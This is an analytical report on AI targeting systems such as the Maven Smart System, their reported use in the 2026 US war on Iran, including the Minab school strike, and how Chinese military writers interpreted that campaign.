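# Chinese and Russian responses to the use of AI targeting in combat

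## What AI targeting systems do and where they have been used

AI targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to detect, identify, rank or assign targets for attack, whether a person or the machine makes the final choice. Ukraine, Israel and the United States have all used it in war since 2022. The United States made the largest use of it so far in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. China and Russia, the two main military rivals of the United States, have watched these wars closely, but both were already building military AI before the first one started. A major difficulty is telling their responses to Western AI apart from work already under way. Doing so depends on what the systems do and how much of that an outsider can see.

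### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. American doctrine lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. These steps long predate AI and are the same whether a staff uses paper maps or software. AI changes how long each step takes and how many people it needs.

AI targeting systems can use image recognition to search drone and satellite footage for targets such as missile launchers. Until recently, analysts had to watch this footage themselves, and they could not keep up. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an account of the main American system from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its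 imagery. To automate the first review, engineers train a neural network on large numbers of pictures in which people have marked vehicles. The network learns to draw a box around similar shapes in new footage, with a label and a score for how good the match is. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. Somebody also has to decide how high a score must be before the box appears. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system more likely to miss a camouflaged launcher.

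A box in a video frame is weak evidence by itself, so the software compares it with data from other sensors covering the same place around the same time, such as a radar return, an intercepted radio signal or a recent satellite picture. This process is called sensor fusion. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the American programme, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS reports that by 2024 Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its system. Errors in the sources carry over into the combined data. If an old database lists a building as a barracks, the commander will see a barracks on the map, and an outdated record of that kind is the most likely cause of the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war.

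With hundreds of confirmed objects on the map, the staff must decide which to strike first. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders generating target lists by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior officers) and ranking them by strategic importance. The ranking is only as good as the priorities people have given the software. The software then matches weapons to targets. For our launcher, it compares the aircraft and missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and proposes a route and a munition. Some tools also estimate the harm to nearby civilians.

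After a person approves the strike and the force carries it out, new sensor data and software help to judge whether the launcher is destroyed or needs a second missile. According to Klare, the American system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. This increases tempo, the number of targets a force processes or strikes in a given time, because each day's list can start from the previous day's results without a long pause for staff work. Once finding and matching take minutes, human review and the supply of munitions become the slowest parts of the chain, and reviewers face pressure to hurry.

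### Software that advises, weapons that home in, weapons that choose

Three quite different things go by the name of military AI, and reports on the Iran war often ran them together.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. One example is the US Army's Project Talon, which soldiers of an artillery brigade used in their operations centre during an exercise in March 2026. The software analysed data from many sources and recommended targets, but it did not fire weapons. A soldier made the final decision each time, according to the official caption in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* gallery.

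Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. A common example is its use on small attack drones in Ukraine. The pilot flies the drone by video link, which jamming or low ground often breaks in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most. If the drone has a guidance module, the pilot can mark a target such as a truck on the screen while the picture is still good. The drone's computer then searches for the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it centred, so the attack can continue after the link is lost.

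Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human choice. Israel's Harpy, a design several decades old, flies to an area its operators have set, circles until it detects a radar signal, and dives on the source. It does not need modern AI, because a working radar is easy to recognise by its signal. China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s.

These categories overlap. A drone that loses its marked truck in smoke and locks on to a similar one has, in effect, chosen its own target. An officer who accepts every suggestion within seconds, a habit researchers call automation bias, adds very little to the software's choice. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London institute, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality". A system's label therefore reveals less than it seems to, because two armies may both have a person in the decision chain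 but give that person very different amounts of time and authority.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The American system at the centre of the Iran war is a decision-support system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have computers sort through drone video from the Middle East. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining large, incompatible datasets, stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main contractor since. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including its image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform people use, which combines the output of those models with many other feeds on one map.

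Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System at a Palantir conference in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the demonstration. With a few mouse clicks, the user turns an object on the map into a formal detection, which moves into a workflow. The system proposes courses of action and helps identify the best unit or aircraft for the job. The user then selects an option and sends it on for execution. Stanley said staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

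According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a targeting staff of 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. This is the best-known figure for the labour the system saves, but it rests on exercises in 2023 and 2024, so it is evidence about staff work and not about results against an enemy. The reduction in staff does explain the demand for Maven. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the system worth $480 million in May 2024, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Katrina Manson,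 a journalist who has written a book on the programme, saw the order as an attempt to speed up changes already under way rather than a result of the war.

Targeting systems began using large language models later than image-recognition models. Large language models are programs trained on huge quantities of text that can answer questions, summarise and draft. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks. The older image-recognition models still spot possible targets. A language model lets an officer question the combined data in plain English, searches documents, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. An unnamed official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Both figures deserve little weight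 because nobody has published the method behind them.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. But *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. No data has been published on how long reviewers spend on each target or how often they reject a suggestion. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform that generates targets for people to review is "fundamentally different" from one through which a command does its targeting outright, and suggested that Maven's new status could in theory lead from the first to the second.

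### Where armed forces have used it

**Ukraine, from 2022.** Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian forces began combining drone video, satellite images and other reports in shared digital maps, partly with Palantir's software. American officers in Germany reportedly used Maven to locate Russian equipment and passed the positions to Kyiv. Small drones later gained terminal guidance as jamming grew worse. Of the four cases, this one has the longest record and is the only one in which the opponent was a large modern army with its own electronic warfare.

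Israeli journalists, drawing on interviews with intelligence officers, described two systems used in Gaza from October 2023. One proposed buildings to strike, and the other rated individual people as likely militants. The Israeli military replied that its analysts check targets independently and that the second system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. The dispute was about how well people reviewed the systems' recommendations. In GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026), the analyst Scott Bade sums up the accusation that operators had grown too comfortable with the recommendations and accepted them without much criticism.

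**Venezuela, January 2026.** American forces used Claude in the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports cited in *US military used Claude for strikes in Iran despite Trump's criticism* (Goreja, 2026). CSIS adds only that it ran through an unspecified Palantir system. This is the least documented case listed here, and the model's role, including any part in choosing targets, is not public.

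**Iran, from 28 February 2026.** In the 11 March video, Cooper said that AI tools were cutting work that took hours or days to seconds, but he did not name a product (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). Defense Department officials now say that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

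Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers. Three of them told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was providing real-time targeting and prioritizing targets, according to a shortened version of the story in The News International, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Wall Street Journal listed Claude's tasks as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Olson (2026) quotes this list in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* and asks what it means in practice.

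A lawsuit has since provided stronger evidence for part of this. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treated it as undisputed that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had used a special government version through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. The court also quoted a Pentagon memorandum of 2 March in which Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. In the quoted passage, Michael thus put in writing that Claude was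 part of such a system, without identifying the operation. Anthropic cannot identify the operation because it cannot see what the military types into the model.

Accounts conflict on the role each language model played. In a sworn statement that became public in June, Stanley wrote that Maven uses a version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, and gave the same figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Common Dreams and other outlets took this to mean that Grok had enabled the strikes. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) records a remark by Michael that is hard to reconcile with that reading: the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" before it turned to other suppliers. More likely, the credit belongs to Maven as a whole, and Grok was added later. Michael also said in September that Maven had stopped using Claude months before. But according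 to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the system told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude.

### What China and Russia could see

Much of this information was public. Central Command posted Cooper's updates on its website, which has a section for press releases in Russian. Stanley's demonstration showed the order of steps on the screen. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published videos of strikes on Iran so often that the former official quoted earlier doubted the Pentagon's appeals to operational secrecy. The public budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

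Newspapers and court files supplied the names of the companies, the models and the contract limits in dispute. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) covered the litigation in April, so Chinese readers did not need to search the American press for these details. Commercial satellite images allowed a narrower, independent check. An analyst in Beijing or Moscow can buy images of an Iranian missile base before and after a strike, count the craters, and compare the result with American claims, but cannot tell from the images whether a program or a person first put the base on the target list.

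Russia can learn about AI targeting directly because its own troops have been targets. A Russian battery in Ukraine can time how long it takes for the first shell to arrive after a drone appears overhead. Russian engineers can take apart drones that crash, including their guidance modules. The Chinese military, which has not fought a major war since 1979, depends on published accounts and whatever Russia chooses to share.

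China and Russia cannot judge from public information how well AI targeting works. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in Iran with Al-Monitor (2026), and the Pentagon cited operational security when DefenseScoop asked how its commands were using the system. Error rates, review times and the share of targets that staff would have found without the software are unpublished. Chinese and Russian intelligence services may know more, but the two countries' military writers mostly work from the same videos and articles as everyone else, and that material presents the software too favorably. The former official called Stanley's presentation an "extended Palantir commercial" and said that viewers had come away wrongly believing that AI was running the war.

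## What the Iran campaign did and did not show

Most arguments about the worth of AI targeting start from public figures that the Iran campaign produced. Rivals deciding what to build care about demonstrated value, meaning combat evidence, visible to them, that a capability improves military results. Those results can be tempo, military effect (which depends on whether the strikes hit the right things and weakened the enemy), or the outcome of the war. Each needs separate evidence, because a force can get faster without getting more accurate, and it can hit everything it aims at and still not win. The Iran campaign produced far more evidence about tempo than about effect or outcome.

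### The strike counts

Central Command (CENTCOM) began the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, at 1:15 a.m. Washington time on 28 February 2026. Defense One (2026), drawing on the command's fact sheet and statements by military units, reported more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. Early on 4 March, Cooper gave a total of nearly 2,000 in under 100 hours, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, and later that day the military reported more than 2,000 in four days. CENTCOM then reported about 6,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 by 28 March in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and more than 13,000 by 6 April in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). A ceasefire took effect within two days of the last count.

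| Date | Day of the war | Targets struck by US forces (running total) | Rough daily average since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1 (first 24 hours) | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 March | 4 | about 2,000 | 330 |
| 12 March | 13 | about 6,000 | 440 |
| 28 March | 29 | over 11,000 | 310 |
| 6 April | 38 | over 13,000 | 220 |

The official totals are round numbers, so the averages are approximate. The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026) gives a CSIS estimate of 273 a day for the last two weeks. These figures exclude Israeli strikes. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, Israel hit over 750 targets on the first day and probably more than half of the two countries' combined total of 15,000 by day 14.

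These numbers became famous through a comparison with the war against Islamic State. Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI and humanitarian law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that the American-led coalition struck around 2,000 targets in its first six months in Iraq and Syria, about as many as US forces struck in Iran in four days. That is about 500 targets a day in Iran, compared with about 11 a day in Iraq and Syria. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported her figures on 12 March in *US carried out as many strikes on Iran in 4 days*.

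The figure for Islamic State is probably too low. *US Airstrikes against ISIS Destroy 184 Humvees and 58 Tanks* (Military.com, 2015) gives Central Command's count of more than 3,200 targets in just over 1,600 strike missions between 8 August 2014 and 7 January 2015, or about 21 targets a day. *Central Command Updates Iraq-Syria Target Counts* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that the coalition had hit 5,314 targets in 2,893 airstrikes by 17 March. These counts suggest a little over 2,000 airstrikes in the first six months. The comparison most likely counts targets in Iran but airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, and one airstrike can hit several targets.

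When targets are compared with targets, the pace of the first four days in Iran was about 24 times the earlier pace, which is still a very large difference but less than the 45 times implied by the popular version. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, found no American or Israeli campaign in recent decades that hit as many targets a day in its opening days (*Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign*, 2026). It also warns that armed forces may publish counts of targets, strikes or munitions, and that there is no fixed ratio between them.

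### How much of the pace came from AI

In 2014 the coalition was hunting an enemy that moved. It mostly hit Humvees, tanks, other vehicles and infantry fighting positions, and had to find each one shortly before striking it. The American targets in Iran included headquarters, air defence sites, missile bases and weapons factories, many of which had stood in the same place for years. CSIS notes that on the first day US forces were working from a long-standing Central Command target list, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the same at a press conference on 2 March. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes him on "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against these targets. The first day's 1,000 strikes are therefore poor evidence that software can find targets quickly, because staff had found most of the targets before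 the war.

Aircraft and munitions explain much of the rest. The United States had assembled carriers, submarines, all three of its heavy bomber types and most of its fighter types for the operation. CSIS explains the changes in pace without mentioning software. It suggests that the pace eased after the first day because commanders were conserving their long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. The pace rose again between days 7 and 10, when Iran's air defences had become weak enough for planes to fly over the country and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000. After that, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest.

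The 2025 US bombing campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen is a better test than the war on Islamic State. By Airwars' tally, the United States declared just over 1,000 targets struck in 52 days, or a little under 20 a day. Central Command ran both the Yemen and Iran campaigns, and it already had Maven for the first. Maven improved between the two campaigns, and language models became a bigger part of it. But the Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day over 38 days, and the software changes are unlikely to explain an eighteenfold difference. A bigger force and a much longer list of known targets are more likely explanations.

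AI probably matters most once a prepared target list begins to run out. The Israeli magazine +972, cited by Airwars, found that before October 2023 the Israeli air force would have run out of targets of military value if it had struck 100 to 200 a day. In Gaza, with an AI system proposing new targets, Israel averaged about 478 a day for more than three weeks. The magazine also described very hurried human review, so slower reviewers might have rejected some of the extra targets.

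The evidence on this point is mixed for Iran. US forces kept up several hundred strikes a day for five weeks, which suggests that new targets kept arriving. But CSIS thinks the supply probably slowed as the original list ran down, because staff still had to identify each new target, validate it and build it into an attack plan. Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, reports that language models had raised Maven's processing rate from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. If that is right, the software could handle at least ten times as many targets as US forces struck on an ordinary day, and faster software would not have raised the pace of strikes.

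People familiar with a later Pentagon inquiry described a more modest gain, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. They said that in earlier conflicts staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list and checking it against the aims of the operation, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes. This fits Cooper's remark about hours becoming seconds and makes it very likely that Maven contributed something to the pace, but nobody outside the Pentagon can quantify that contribution. Al-Monitor could only assume that Maven had played a central role, and most other coverage rests on the same assumption.

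### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The claim that 20 people using Maven can match the 2,000-person targeting staff of the 2003 Iraq war predates the war on Iran. CSET takes it from an August 2024 study by one of its researchers, Emelia Probasco. It is based on exercises from Scarlet Dragon, a series in which the US Army has tested Maven since 2020. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, the Army later set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. On the first day in Iran, US forces struck about 42 targets an hour.

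The comparison matches the two groups on the volume of work but on little else. The 2003 staff were fighting a war, and according to one defence technology expert, planners in earlier conflicts often printed documents and waited for senior commanders to approve them. The small team worked in exercises where no enemy was hiding, moving or setting out decoys, so the results cannot show that it would have chosen the right targets. The saving also depends on data already being in a form the software can read. When CSET studied two other military tasks, supplying ammunition and planning daily air sorties, it found that the main obstacle was getting at data scattered across individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

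In March 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that targeting a thousand sites in 2003 had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent in two weeks. This implies a reduction in labor of at least 600 to 1, compared with the Army's 100 to 1, and a 2003 workforce no more than a twentieth the size of the Army's figure. Either the two claims describe different tasks or one of them is wrong. Palantir sells the product, and Sankar's figure leaves out the years of earlier work on the Iranian list that Caine described.

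Even so, a large saving in staff work is plausible, and a rival would be right to take it seriously. A force can use the saved hours to work faster or to check more carefully. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon cut the teams that looked for civilians near targets.

### What the strikes hit

Some evidence suggests that the campaign worked militarily. Iranian missile and drone launches fell steeply after the first four days, and by day 16 the Israeli military reported that 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action, according to CSIS. Iran kept launching at a lower rate and damaged energy facilities around the Gulf. This evidence does not separate AI's contribution from that of the bombers. The most specific claim of a benefit from AI concerns aircrew safety. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting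 the time for a threat warning to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

The best-documented evidence on the quality of the targeting is a failure on 28 February, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fragments came from a type of American missile that Iran does not have, though President Trump at first blamed Iran.

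Counts of the dead differ, partly because some include only children. Iranian health officials and state media reported at least 175 deaths in the first week. Later in March, Iran gave a figure of at least 168, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children. Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon inquiry, carried in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, mentions 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and totals for all the dead still range from 156 to 175.

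The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's elite military force. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains how the error went uncorrected. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed that the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database that staff use to develop targets. Others reviewed the building in later years but did not correct the entry.

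In March, no one had confirmed that AI played a part in the strike. In September, Bloomberg described the unreleased inquiry, citing anonymous officials. They said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left staff less time to finalise targets, and no member of the civilian harm team had reviewed the site. They also said some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

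These positions conflict less than they appear to. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. There is also no sign that Maven malfunctioned. A former senior defence official told the Financial Times that the building may have been on target lists for years, according to Business Standard. But if the officials are right, AI did play a part, because people skipped a check they believed the machine was making. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter said these tools had already found some anomalies. The check was therefore technically possible, and the school may not have been the only bad entry.

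One disaster among 13,000 targets does not establish an error rate, but it does show how a faster pace of strikes can make an old kind of mistake more dangerous. Suppose that one entry in 200 on a target list is out of date. A force striking 20 targets a day would act on a bad entry about once every ten days, with some chance to notice the first mistake before making the second. At 1,000 targets a day, it would make five such mistakes on the first day, on average. Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Naval Analyses' programme on autonomy and AI and advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

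Lewis also thinks that checking the result of a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. Without that check, he argues, a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Rivals trying to judge the demonstrated value of AI targeting cannot see an American error rate, and the Pentagon does not have a reliable one either unless it has checked its strikes in this way. The human rights group HRANA had recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths by April, but that total cannot substitute for an error rate. Airwars cautions that such numbers also depend on the type of target, population density, the rules of engagement and intelligence quality.

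### Tempo and victory

Cooper has said that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, reviewed the president's stated goals in June and judged that the United States had achieved none of them. Both claims can be true because Cooper was describing the damage done to Iran, while Turse was assessing whether the war had achieved its purpose.

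The April ceasefire led to a memorandum of understanding in June, which soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. In July, US forces bombed Iran's southern coast and the area around the strait for two weeks. Cooper then advised Washington to stop. According to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), he said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, his forces had hit most of the designated targets, and there was no point in continuing in the same way.

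Cooper meant that Central Command was running out of targets in the Hormuz campaign, though later accounts, including Newsweek's, present this as running out of targets in Iran as a whole. About 20 percent of the targets designated for Epic Fury remained, and he named a return to major combat to strike them as a possible next step. The shortage of targets was only one of the reasons Trump paused the bombing on 24 July. Caine had warned of a shortage of air defence interceptors, and Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) cites regional officials who said the pause was meant to protect talks that Oman was holding with Tehran.

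The war is still unresolved. On 1 December a Qatari official was trying to revive negotiations that had been deadlocked for months, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 4 December the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports at least 17 attacks on ships in November and oil prices more than 30 percent above their prewar level. The White House says the shipping lanes are open, and Trump says the American blockade of Iranian ports makes a deal unnecessary.

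Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that armed forces use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised. The military historian John Arquilla argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power failed yet again in Iran, even with the help of AI.

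A planning tool should not, however, be judged by whether a war achieves its political aims. Maven helps a staff choose and schedule strikes, and former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems largely worked as programmed. If the president chooses an aim that bombing cannot achieve, organising the bombing better will not help. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* paraphrases a diplomat as saying that AI seemed to have helped with operations but not with strategy.

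The reply is right about the software, but it does not justify the larger claims people made for it. Hegseth promised in January that an "AI-first" strategy would open a new era of American dominance, and a speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, argued that cutting a kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking tankers and American forces in the region, an outcome that is good evidence against such large claims.

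Cooper's advice in July also points to a military limit, since processing targets quickly helps less once a force has hit most of the important ones. His forces had struck most of their intended targets around Hormuz, but Iran could still threaten ships with mines and other weapons that are easy to hide or replace. An American commander would take much longer to reach that limit against China or Russia, which have far more launchers, ships and headquarters than Iran and far stronger defences around them. The bottleneck there might be finding targets that move, or getting aircraft and missiles through to them. The campaign in Iran, where US planes flew over much of the country with few restrictions after the first week or so, offers little evidence on either.

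## How Chinese military writers interpret American AI targeting

Within weeks of the first strikes on Iran, writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, began publishing lessons from the American use of AI. Many saw the campaign as an early case of intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI, data and unmanned systems shape every part of operations. Their articles are much better evidence of what Chinese officers are thinking about than of what the PLA will do, because a lesson becomes policy only when someone with authority turns it into an order, budget, training manual or new unit. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer who studies the PLA at the research firm BluePath Labs, surveyed this writing in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* and concluded that it does not prove the PLA has changed its doctrine, forces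 or purchases because of the war.

### Whose words carry weight

The most authoritative texts are Communist Party decisions, defence white papers and statements by Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. These can bind the whole force, but they are few and vague. Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, a Japanese account of intelligentized warfare, traces the concept's first use in an official document to the 2019 white paper. In 2020 a Party plenum told the PLA to pursue mechanisation, networked forces and intelligentization at the same time, and that policy still stands. Yet no law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare. In late July 2026 Xi called for deeper use of AI in planning and command, according to the Serbian tabloid Alo in *Počinje rat budućnosti*.

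PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, carries less authority than the leadership but more than any individual officer. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published in War on the Rocks, explains that nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional approval. Its articles are therefore good evidence of what the PLA is willing to endorse in public. They do not show what officers privately believe, and its editorials do not commit funding.

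Most of the detailed work comes from officers at military academies and research institutes, especially the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the National Defence University and the National University of Defense Technology. Several wrote about Iran in PLA Daily. The newspaper's editors approved those arguments for publication, but they remain the officers' own views, and no commander has to act on them.

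Civilian scholars and retired officers have the least authority, though they often write more freely. *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, 2024), a study of AI in American military strategy by two Shanghai academics, predicted well before the Iran war that the American programme would push other states to adapt, and urged China to prepare. China Military Bugle, a PLA-affiliated account launched on X in 2024, posted its lessons from the war as early as 3 March, as Deepak (2026) notes in *China's military lessons and strategic posture in the Iran war*. X is blocked in China, so the post was meant for foreigners and is a poor guide to what officers tell each other.

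Many people outside the PLA's own institutes did not see AI as the war's main lesson. *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that Chinese analysts mostly thought the war had exposed weaknesses in Trump's leadership, American military capabilities and the unity of American alliances. Fu Qianshao, a former Chinese air force colonel, told CNN that his main lesson was about China's own defences, because Iran had found ways past American missile interceptors. *US experience fighting Iran offers lessons for China, experts say*, by Lendon, Zhuang and Chang, also quotes the military analyst Song Zongping, who was struck by the sight of real combat. A search for Chinese articles about AI and Iran will miss this wider discussion and make AI look more central than it was.

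### The PLA Daily commentary of 23 April

The best-known Chinese endorsement of AI targeting is a PLA Daily commentary of 23 April 2026, which Liu Zhen reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* for the South China Morning Post. The commentary said the Iran war was the first in which a military had used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. It took this as practical proof of AI's "significant strategic value". It also called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare and said AI-driven war was at a "turning point".

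The claim about the whole cycle fits what American officials have said the Maven Smart System can do, but it goes further than the public evidence on what the system did in Iran. The word "first" is also doubtful, because Central Command already had Maven during its 2025 campaign in Yemen, and no published account establishes that a step was missing then. Iran may instead have been the first war in which outsiders heard about all the steps.

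The PLA Daily commentary urged the PLA to move AI into combat use quickly, calling this "inevitable" and necessary for an advantage in future wars. But the areas it singled out mainly concern intelligent situational awareness, meaning software that turns sensor data into a current picture of the battlefield. One example was "active early warning", in which AI identifies targets, tracks the enemy in real time, warns of threats and predicts the enemy's intentions.

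Most of this concerns finding, fixing and tracking targets, the first half of the kill chain. The nearest American parallel is General Conley's claim about faster threat warnings in the cockpit. Starting with these tasks is sensible for a force that might have to survive an American opening attack, although the same picture of the battlefield would also help the PLA to attack. Predicting intent is the most ambitious item on the list. A commander's plan is harder for a program to recognise than a launcher's movement because no single image shows it, and the PLA has little combat data of its own with which to train a program to predict intent.

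### Old intelligence and new networks

According to Breaking Defense's summary, Kuang Lasheng, a researcher at AMS, argues that American AI could speed up targeting because it had data from years of earlier work. That work consisted of gathering intelligence from human sources and technical collection, recording how people and units moved from day to day, and rehearsing before the war. Kuang calls this "pre-positioned intelligence preparation" and treats it as the foundation of military action. He also warns that a powerful algorithm is of little use if its information is unreliable or out of date.

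Kuang's reading fits the known facts better than the April commentary does, since it accounts for both the long-prepared target list and the outdated record that probably led to the Minab strike. Unlike the commentary, it also implies that a military that bought a copy of Maven would not get American results without first having a long and accurate record of the enemy's bases and habits. The PLA may well have such a record for Taiwan, where it has watched the same bases for decades, but building one for American forces that disperse across the Pacific would be harder.

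Xu Fangming, also at AMS, focused more on how the parts connect. In a PLA Daily article of 13 April, he argued that the war had accelerated a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled kill webs. A kill web is a network in which any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon, so losing one node does not stop the strike. Suppose a drone finds a missile battery, but the enemy then destroys the drone's control station. The strike would fail in a linear chain, but in a web another station could pick up the drone's data or a satellite could take over the tracking, and software would find a ship or aircraft that can still fire.

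The Iran campaign was only a limited test of this idea, because a web is most useful when an enemy is destroying parts of it, and Iran could do far less damage to the American network than China or Russia could. Xu's colleagues Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei drew some of their lessons from the Iranian side. On 12 April they described a move towards "systems competition", in which a weaker force spreads out its command, attacks the nodes that hold an opponent's system together and wears it down with cheap weapons. Other Chinese writers said supply depots and data centres were useful targets too.

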